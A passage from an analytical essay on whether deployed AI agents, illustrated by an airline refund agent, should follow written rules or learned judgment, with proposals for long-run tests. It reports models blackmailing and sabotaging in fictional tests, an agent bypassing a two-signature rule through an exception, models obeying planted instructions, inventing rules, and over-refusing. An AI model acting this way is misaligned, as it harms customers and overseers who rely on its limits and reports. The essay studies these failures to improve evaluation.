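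The improvement on other scenarios matters more for the dispute, because a rule about flour would not help a model decide what to do about a saver fare. The researchers also checked whether the models had only become more lenient. They shuffled the six levels of violation and compared the models' refusal rates with people's. The rates matched best when the levels were in their true order, so the models had learned to treat small violations differently from large ones.

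But matching people's refusal rate is a strange goal for a deployed agent. About 27 percent of people would turn away the torn shirt, so a model that matched their rate would refuse about 27 of every 100 customers with the same torn shirt. When the researchers turned off the randomness in the fine-tuned models' answers, the models mostly gave one verdict for each combination. A company that wants to treat customers equally should turn off the randomness too, then check whether each verdict is the one it wants.

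All 13 models date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with 2026 models. Claude Opus 4.5, released slightly later, erred in the other direction when it found the airline workaround, apparently out of sympathy. The refusal rates are therefore a poor guide to how a current agent would behave.

### Teaching a model why

More recent evidence also supports training on reasons rather than verdicts alone. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22 percent of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant passed up a similar chance reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned openly about its values, the rate fell to about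 3 percent.

In another training set, users rather than the assistant faced ethical dilemmas, and the assistant advised them in line with Anthropic's written principles. The model did as well on the test with 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this material as it had with 85 million tokens of the test-like examples, and it did better on a broader assessment of misconduct. Training on scenarios that resembled the test had reduced misconduct on the test without improving behaviour on separate checks, so a company that trains on its own test cases may learn very little from passing them.

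Blackmail is a very different case from a refund, and Anthropic designed both the training and the tests. Kutasov and colleagues also say they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would still do serious harm.

### The case for judgment and the case for rules

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's public statement of its written principles, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) distinguish between giving a model clear rules and cultivating values and judgment that it applies to each situation. They generally prefer judgment. They trust Claude to work without a rigid checklist, as people trust experienced professionals, and they think that unexplained rules can teach a model the wrong lesson about itself. For example, if Claude learned always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this didn't help the person, it might generalise to caring more about protecting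 itself than about the person it is talking to.

Advocates of training agents to judge exceptions concede that rules have some advantages over judgment. Rules are more transparent and predictable, and people can spot violations more easily. Rules also don't rely on the good sense of whoever follows them, and they make a model harder to manipulate.

Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints. Askell and colleagues think firm rules make most sense when errors would be very harmful, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Claude is supposed to keep to the hard constraints even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise, so people who know this have less reason to try to argue it out of them.

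None of this gives Claude general permission to waive refund policies. Askell and colleagues want it to respect client companies' right to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them. An airline's ban on changing saver fares is presumably such a decision.

OpenAI gives explicit rules a larger role. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a specification that combines background values with "explicit, legible rules" and has a process for changing individual parts. OpenAI argues that legible rules give more people something concrete to examine, question and improve. This seems to us the best argument for written norms in a business. A customer can point to a clause and a manager can change it in an afternoon, but behavior that a model learned in training is harder to find and remove.

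Microsoft emphasizes limits even more. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI says it aims to build AI that works mostly in particular domains and without a high degree of autonomy. The company's September 2026 draft code of conduct ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

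Even that requirement needs interpretation. If a passenger upgrades her basic economy ticket so she can change her flight, she has followed every clause, but the agent still has to judge whether she is working around the rules.

### Whether judgment escapes the long tail

A model learns judgment from a finite set of cases, so its judgment can also fail in situations its training didn't cover, though critics of written rules sometimes treat judgment as the solution to rare cases. Kutasov and colleagues trace Claude 4's blackmail largely to such a gap in training. Nearly all of the relevant safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. They think that when it later worked as an agent, it fell back on patterns from the general text it first learned from, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

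Judgment can still cover more cases than a list of clauses, because a model can apply one lesson to many situations. But what else the lesson will change is hard to predict. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained open models on single values from Anthropic's constitution and measured how much each model's support for the other values changed. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted the effect (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the patterns of activity inside the model predicted it better (0.45). They also cite a finding that models trained to be more empathetic were more likely to promote conspiracy theories. An airline that trains its agent to show more compassion can't tell from the wording of that goal whether the agent will also become easier to deceive, so it has to test.

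Developers have tried to fill the gaps by training a model on the right motivations before its final training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) finds that this helps when the final training is fully specified but is "not a comprehensive fix" when that training is deficient. The benefit was also smaller when the model learned from rewards in the final stage (reinforcement learning) than when it learned from worked examples. In Anthropic's experiments, the benefit of similar material lasted through reinforcement learning, so the result probably depends on the details. Gaps in the written principles can also carry over into training because, as Anthropic explains, a specification that leaves a conflict unresolved often produces mixed training signals.

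Learned judgment can also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulated assistants that stay close to their users' past values and found that these assistants can hold people back when circumstances change. The result comes from a mathematical model, not real users, but an agent trained on last year's staff decisions has a simpler version of the same problem.

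A model trained to waive rules in exceptional cases can also waive them in ordinary ones. Suppose training enables the hypothetical airline's agent to settle 750 of its 1,000 daily exceptions correctly. If the agent also wrongly overrides the rules in 1 percent of the other 99,000 cases, it makes 990 new mistakes a day. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the airline is then worse off than before, and the training is worthwhile only if the agent wrongly overrides the rules in less than about 0.76 percent of ordinary cases. The experiment with 303 people can't be used to estimate this rate because it contained few ordinary requests.

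### Pressure, stories and missing rules

Rigid models have one clear advantage over people in that stories sway them less. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), changing the story around a request hardly changed eight models' verdicts when a rule governed the case, while people's verdicts changed about 100 times as much. A model trained to decide as people do might become easier to sway with a sad story. But the rigid models were still vulnerable to planted instructions, since seven of the eight complied when a single added line reversed the decision rule.

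An agent under pressure to finish can also misuse an exception in the rules. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) describes a small model, Gemma 4 12B, that had to pay out a research grant. The payment needed two signatures and had one. After the second reminder to continue, the model paid through a procedure meant for payments that a bank had returned, even though it had just written down that restriction. When the user stated the rule directly instead of leaving it in an internal document, the same model withheld the payment through six reminders. This is only one run of one task, but it suggests a company should put its most important rules in the agent's direct instructions.

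Models may also rely on judgment when they appear to be applying a rule. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) tested five models on whether conduct complied with regulations in 20 domains. Many of their correct verdicts stayed the same after the researchers deleted the rule, replaced it with another or reversed its meaning. These changes affected the verdicts much more in cases where the rule determined the outcome. A model's general sense of what is acceptable will often agree with an ordinary refund policy, so a company with an unusual policy should test its agent on the clauses that differ from common practice.

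### Learning rules that nobody wrote down

New employees learn many local expectations by watching colleagues, and an agent with good judgment might do the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested this in a simulated community with settings such as a café and a post office. A newcomer must complete tasks, such as ordering at the counter and leaving, under a hidden norm that applies to everyone. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary. For example, people may leave only by the left door or move only on even-numbered turns. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a visible red X.

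The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm, then has to complete new tasks without breaking it. In the familiar layout, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 percent of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 percent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7 percent. People reached 88.0 percent, but that figure counts only the best of about four people on each norm.

The models also inferred rules that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final statements, 43 percent had no basis in the true norm, and another 29 percent repeated its task instructions. In one case it correctly described an oddly shaped queue but also invented a required exit route and off-limits areas. An airline's agent that learned this way might see staff refuse several refunds on a Friday and conclude that Friday refunds are forbidden.

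Models learned mostly from their own penalties. GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups, and it held to this rule even though 173 moves by others contradicted it and drew no penalty. It revised the rule only after it was penalized itself. An agent that has to break a rule to learn it is unsuitable wherever a single breach would do serious harm.

Fine-tuning helped a small model only a little, raising its success from zero to 13.7 percent on norms left out of its training. Larger models may respond better.

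NormGym is weak evidence about the torn shirt, where common sense helps, because it has agents guess things common sense can't settle, such as which door people may use. It is much better evidence for writing local rules down, since telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its success.

### Dividing decisions between rules and judgment

A company can combine the two approaches by using fixed rules where errors are grave and cases are clear, and judgment elsewhere. That formula leaves out decisions that are grave but unclear, which are better left to a person. For the airline, the division might look like this:

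| | Cases are easy to recognise | Cases are hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors are grave** | Fixed rule: never show one passenger's booking to another | A person decides: rebooking a child who is flying alone |
| **Errors are cheap** | Fixed rule: the weight limit for a bag | Agent's judgment: waiving a $30 fee after a family emergency |

A rule in the top left will sometimes give a bad result, and the company has to accept this. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025) includes a test case in which an agent must never disable safety devices, and a user asks it to turn off a smoke detector for 15 minutes to reset it. The request is probably honest, but the agent can't inspect the room, and wrongly agreeing could kill someone. If the agent refuses, an honest user has to spend a few minutes on a ladder resetting the detector by hand.

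In the bottom right, the airline can give its agent a goodwill budget. If the payment software limits waivers to $50 each and $5,000 a day in total, the airline can't lose more than $5,000 a day to them, however moving the customers' stories are. Staff can read a sample of the waivers each week and turn the common ones into clauses. They should compare the agent's decisions across similar cases as well as read its reasons, because GPT-4o easily found reasons for refusing to spend an extra cent.

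The agent should not decide which of its rules are firm, because every rule would then depend on its judgment. Anthropic chooses Claude's hard constraints, and the airline has to choose which refund rules are firm. As with the operating domain, the line between firm rules and those that allow exceptions should depend wherever possible on facts that software can check, such as the amount of a payment or the age of a passenger.

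The manager who decides which rules are firm and what is left to the agent's judgment should also be accountable for both improper refunds and complaints. A manager accountable only for improper refunds will tend to make every rule firm, and one accountable only for complaints will tend to leave too much to the agent.

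## Tests that could settle the dispute

Critics and defenders of written rules disagree about what happens over time, so a test has to follow agents while new cases keep arriving and staff keep revising the rules. Most experiments test an agent only once, on cases written for the purpose. As a result, a manager who divides decisions between firm rules and an agent's judgment has little evidence about which will work better over several years.

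### What each side predicts

If written rules cannot keep up with new cases, those cases will go on causing at least as much harm as before, however often a company revises its rules. If the rules can keep up, new cases will cause less harm and each will take fewer hours of human work. The hours matter because a company can always reduce errors by having people check more decisions, which would not show that the rules had improved.

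The test should add up the harm from every wrong verdict, including wrong refusals, instead of counting errors, because one rare mistake can do more harm than all the ordinary ones combined.

The two sides also have to agree on whether to measure harm across all cases or only across new kinds of case. At the hypothetical airline with a moderate tail (*a* = 0.5), new exceptions fall from 1,000 to 52 a day over a year of steady revision. Even if the agent mishandled every one of them at a cost of $20, the daily loss would fall from $20,000 to $1,040. A defender could rightly call this a success, and a critic could rightly reply that the agent handles new kinds of case as badly as before. Harm per 1,000 cases of all kinds matters more to a company deciding whether to use the agent, so it should be the main measure, with the error rate on first encounters reported beside it.

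### Comparing four agents

A decisive experiment would run four agents for at least a year on the same model with the same tools. The frozen-rules agent keeps its original policy. Staff update the revised-rules agent's policy as problems appear. The judgment agent has a short statement of the company's aims instead of a detailed policy, and its developers keep training it on staff decisions and the reasons for them. The combined agent has revised rules for some decisions and trained judgment for the rest. All four face the same cases, which arose after the original rules were written.

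The organisers would have to fix the budgets beforehand, or the agent that got the most attention might win. For example, they could allow 40 staff hours a week to maintain each agent except the frozen one, let each agent refer up to 1 percent of its cases to people, and give each of ten outside teams 100 hours to attack each agent.

They would also need enough cases. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 percent takes about 3,700 independent cases for each system. If the organisers used 4,000 new cases a quarter, and three people each spent three minutes per case deciding the right verdict, the judging would take 600 hours. A large company or a public institute could afford that.

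Besides harm and human hours, the organisers should record the share of legitimate requests completed, new errors on cases that the agent used to get right, and losses to attackers. They should publish a table like this before the first case arrives:

| Result after a year | Counts against |
|---|---|
| Revised rules do as much harm as frozen rules, or do less only because people spend more hours per case | The claim that revision lets rules keep up |
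| With revised rules, harm and human hours both fall, under attack as well | The claim that explicit norms must fail |
| Judgment alone does less harm than revised rules or the combination, at the same cost | The claim that agents need detailed rules |
| The combination does less harm than judgment alone, at the same cost | The claim that companies should abandon rules |

If the agent with frozen rules does no more harm at the end of the year than at the start, the environment probably wasn't open enough for the test to settle the dispute.

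The nearest experiment so far is in *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), which compared four guardrails that allow or refuse an agent's actions. One was a fixed model, and two were models that kept revising their own safety notes in prose. The fourth was a set of formal rules that a model revised and ordinary software checked for conflicts. Each guardrail judged new batches of actions, and after each batch all but the fixed model were updated using feedback.

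By the last round, the formal rules covered between 80 and 89 percent of new actions, depending on the benchmark. On those actions, they scored higher than the other guardrails on F1, a measure that rewards catching unsafe actions and penalizes refusing safe ones (1 is perfect). They led the best rival by 0.02 on one benchmark and 0.09 on another. Adding a model to judge the uncovered actions gave the best results on the full stream. Removing the software check for faulty and conflicting rules lowered the score by 0.13.

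These results favour revised rules, and rules plus judgment even more, but they don't settle the dispute. Nguyen and colleagues shuffled existing benchmarks, so the later batches were unseen but did not reflect a changed world. They did not include a frozen set of formal rules for comparison. Their F1 scores also count a trivial error the same as a disastrous one. They did test deliberately misleading feedback, but nobody was searching the rules for loopholes.

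### How SAIL-ON changed the rules of Monopoly

The best precedent for testing agents in a changing world is Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA (2019) announced it because AI systems that excelled at chess and Go adapted badly to changing conditions. According to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), the programme ran until 2023, with ten teams designing agents and six evaluating them. DARPA kept the two groups separate because tests can't surprise the designers who wrote them.

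*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes a simulator for Monopoly, one of the test games, that can add dice, stretch a square across several spaces or recolour properties. Normally a player must own both Boardwalk and Park Place, the two dark blue properties, before building on either. If the evaluators turn Boardwalk lime green, it becomes a group of its own, and its owner can build on it at once. If they turn both properties lime green, nothing important changes. An agent therefore has to notice a change and work out how it affects the game.

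*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports trials in which an agent played 100 games against three simple opponents. In one game of each trial, the evaluators introduced an unannounced change, which they kept for the remaining games. A detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm before the change. The agent won 76 percent of games before any change. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of trials in which the agent detected the change, and the second is the share of games it won afterwards.

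| Kind of change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes of object or action | 40% / 71% | 47% / 65% | 48% / 29% |
| Changed attributes, such as rents | 90% / 70% | 90% / 94% | 75% / 62% |
| Rearranged board or colour groups | 52% / 75% | 32% / 78% | 32% / 82% |

The agent didn't necessarily recover better from the kinds of change it detected more often. It missed about two-thirds of the hard rearrangements and still won more games than before, probably because its strategy recalculated each property's value from the current board. It detected nearly half of the hard new classes but then won only 29 percent of games, hardly more than the 25 percent that four equal players would average. Holder and colleagues likewise concluded from the whole programme that an agent's performance after a change didn't depend directly on detecting it accurately.

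A later agent did much better on different kinds of change. According to *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023), evaluators tested it on more than 60 hidden changes involving actions, interactions and relations. The agent detected every change except in the category of hard changes to relations, where it detected 80 percent, and it raised no false alarms. It missed changes that only a particular move would reveal. One change took effect only when a player owned all the green properties, which are expensive, and in some trials the agent never owned them all.

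### What carries over from games to norms

Tests of written rules can use the same separation of designers and evaluators, the same unannounced changes and the same baseline agent that doesn't adapt. They should also score detection and recovery separately, because an airline's agent might handle a new kind of request well without noticing that it is new, as the Monopoly agent did with rearranged boards.

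The main difference is that a game shows whether the agent is succeeding. In *NovGrid* (2022), Balloch, Lin and colleagues use a small maze where a yellow key opens a door until the maze changes and only the blue key works. They assume the agent's mission stays the same. An agent that tries the yellow key after the change finds the door stays shut. SAIL-ON's list of novelties does include new rules and goals, as Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues explain in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), but a game still has a winner after the way to win changes.

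The later Monopoly agent could compare its predictions with the board. If it expected a player to have $450 after paying a $50 fine and saw $477, it could work out that the fine was now $23. An agent that follows a refund policy and refuses to take back a torn shirt can't calculate whether the result was bad, because someone has to judge it.

Monopoly agents can also learn by losing, since a change in the fifth game of a trial leaves them 95 more games in which to adapt. An airline's agent, by contrast, can't publish a few passengers' records to find out whether that is forbidden. And the evaluators didn't choose each change to exploit a particular agent's weakness, as a fraudster would.

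A norm experiment should also include trained staff who work from the same rules, since some cases may be too hard for people as well as agents. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested people and 11 agents on Angry Birds, and the people adapted to changes better and faster. Those agents were not language models, but the best human player also had a higher top score than every agent in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests current language-model agents on unfamiliar games. After failing with a single combination of gems, one of these agents revised its own instructions to avoid every combination it had not tried. A company that lets an agent revise its policy could get clauses that are too broad in the same way.

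### How many clean cases are enough

Average harm can be estimated from a few thousand cases, but grave failures are too rare for that. If a failure has probability *p* in each case, *n* independent cases will all be clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

*p* ≈ ln(20) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If an agent has no grave failures in *n* test cases, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient had during a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. To show that an agent has fewer than one grave failure in 100,000 cases, a company needs about 300,000 cases without one (Kaur gives 299,572). If one failure occurs, it needs about 474,000 cases in total.

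The airline handles 100,000 cases a day, so it would need three days to get 300,000 clean cases. But that result would still allow one grave failure every day. In general, showing that something happens less than once in a given period requires three such periods without it, so ruling out more than one grave failure every ten years would take 30 clean years. If the company wants the bound for new exceptions alone, collecting 300,000 of them would take 300 days at 1,000 a day, or almost 16 years at 52 a day.

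Tool-level checks can reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that testing alone needs about three billion clean runs to show a failure rate below one in a billion, and proposes proving most of a program correct and testing only the rest. Suppose software makes a grave failure impossible in 99 percent of the airline's cases. The overall rate then stays below one in 100,000 if the rate in the remaining 1 percent is below one in 1,000, and showing that takes only 3,000 clean cases from that 1 percent.

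Similar test cases provide less evidence than independent ones. If the 300,000 cases are 30,000 situations in ten variations each, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard correction used by Kaur makes them equivalent to about 158,000 independent cases. The measured error rate also depends on the mix of cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends weighting the results for each class of case by how often that class occurs in operation. If half of a test consists of a difficult class with a 10 percent error rate and half of routine cases with a 0.2 percent rate, the raw error rate is 5.1 percent. If the difficult class makes up only 1 percent of real work, the weighted rate is 0.3 percent.

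Like the Good–Turing estimate, even a correct calculation depends on the future resembling the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that certificates based on clean runs hold only under assumptions that the audits do not test.

### Reporting attacks by effort

The 3/*n* formula doesn't work for attacks, because an attacker learns from each attempt. According to Kaur, an expert who sends 100 requests, adjusting each based on the last answer, has run one trial. An independent second trial needs a different attacker who starts from scratch. A vendor that counts every failed request as a clean case can make its agent look far safer than it is.

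Tests should report how many attempts attackers made, because a single success rate can mislead. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their deployment policies. Only about 3.4 percent of the attempts succeeded, yet every model eventually committed every type of violation the organisers targeted. When the researchers replayed a selection of the best attacks, one attempt per target succeeded on 20 to 60 percent of the targets, depending on the model, and ten attempts raised the rate to nearly 100 percent for most models. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist better.

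Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Companies that use similar models may therefore fail together, and tests by ten attack teams that share their methods provide less evidence than ten independent trials.

For the four-agent comparison, the organisers could report the share of teams that obtained a wrong refund within one, ten and 100 hours, and the amount each team took. They should count every attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which covers a follow-up competition, distinguishes attempts from submissions, which participants sent for judging after seeing the agent's response. A success rate based on submissions alone would probably be too high.

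A failed attack is reassuring only if the attackers were good enough to find a weakness. Organisers can measure this by having each team attack some rule bases with known gaps and some without. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones, so a failure divides the odds that a system is unsafe by nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable systems, a failure would cut the odds by only a third.

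### What could spoil the result

People who write both the rules and the test tend to test what they thought of while writing the rules. SAIL-ON avoided this by keeping its teams apart, but Holder and colleagues acknowledge that the secrecy makes it hard for reviewers to verify the results. The organisers could publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed cases before the test and the cases themselves afterwards, so anyone could check that nobody had changed them.

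Test cases can also leak into training data. An agent trained on the cases, or on discussions of them, may recall an answer instead of working one out. Organisers can prevent this at first by using cases that arose after the rules and the model were finished, but they need a fresh set after every update to either. A model may also behave more carefully if it recognises a test, so organisers should mix test cases into ordinary work where this is safe.

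*Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company may have no reference answer for a novel case. Scoring agents against a disputed answer easily distorts the results, as the earlier benchmarks show. A panel of staff and customers should therefore decide each case before seeing what any agent did. If the panel splits, as people did over the torn shirt, the organisers should put the case in a separate category and report what each agent chose without marking it right or wrong.

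Using a language model as the judge would be cheaper but risky, particularly when the agents being compared change. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that a judge's error rate can shift when the agent changes, even if the judge stays the same. On τ-bench, one judge confidently preferred the version of an agent that the benchmark's own scoring ranked lower. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that judges also change some verdicts when a policy is reworded without changing its meaning. If a judge applies the agent's current rules, the revised-rules agent might appear to improve or decline only because its staff had reworded them.

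An agent can keep its error count low by refusing difficult requests or referring them to people. The fixed limit on referrals prevents part of this, and counting wrong refusals as errors prevents much of the rest. The test also needs plenty of ordinary requests, because an agent that becomes more cautious after each mistake may start refusing those too.

### What companies could publish now

Companies that run agents already have much of the relevant data. Each month they could publish:

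- the number of cases, the number of wrong verdicts found and their total cost, including refusals that staff later reversed;
- how long before each error someone had last revised the rule involved;
- staff hours spent on revising rules, answering referrals and checking decisions;
- the number of kinds of exception seen for the first time;
- for each repaired gap, who found it first and how much it had cost.

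None of this requires publishing customers' records, and companies can withhold the details of a gap until they have closed it. Some systems already record most of what is needed. Omran and colleagues describe one that logs which correction rules it checked and applied in each case, and an expert must approve every new rule.

The figures need clear denominators. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures and found only one result that gave the exact number of both failures and trials. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, stated that 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. But the company sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers couldn't calculate the share of harmful responses. An airline could cause the same confusion by counting errors per customer in one month and per conversation in the next.

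Published trends alone would not show that better rules caused an improvement, because companies also upgrade their models. To separate the two effects, a company can run a second copy of the current model in the background under last January's rules. This copy decides each new case but can't act on its decisions, and staff compare them with the live agent's decisions on a random sample. If the old rules do as well as the new ones, the year's revisions produced no measurable improvement. The test costs little more than running the model twice.
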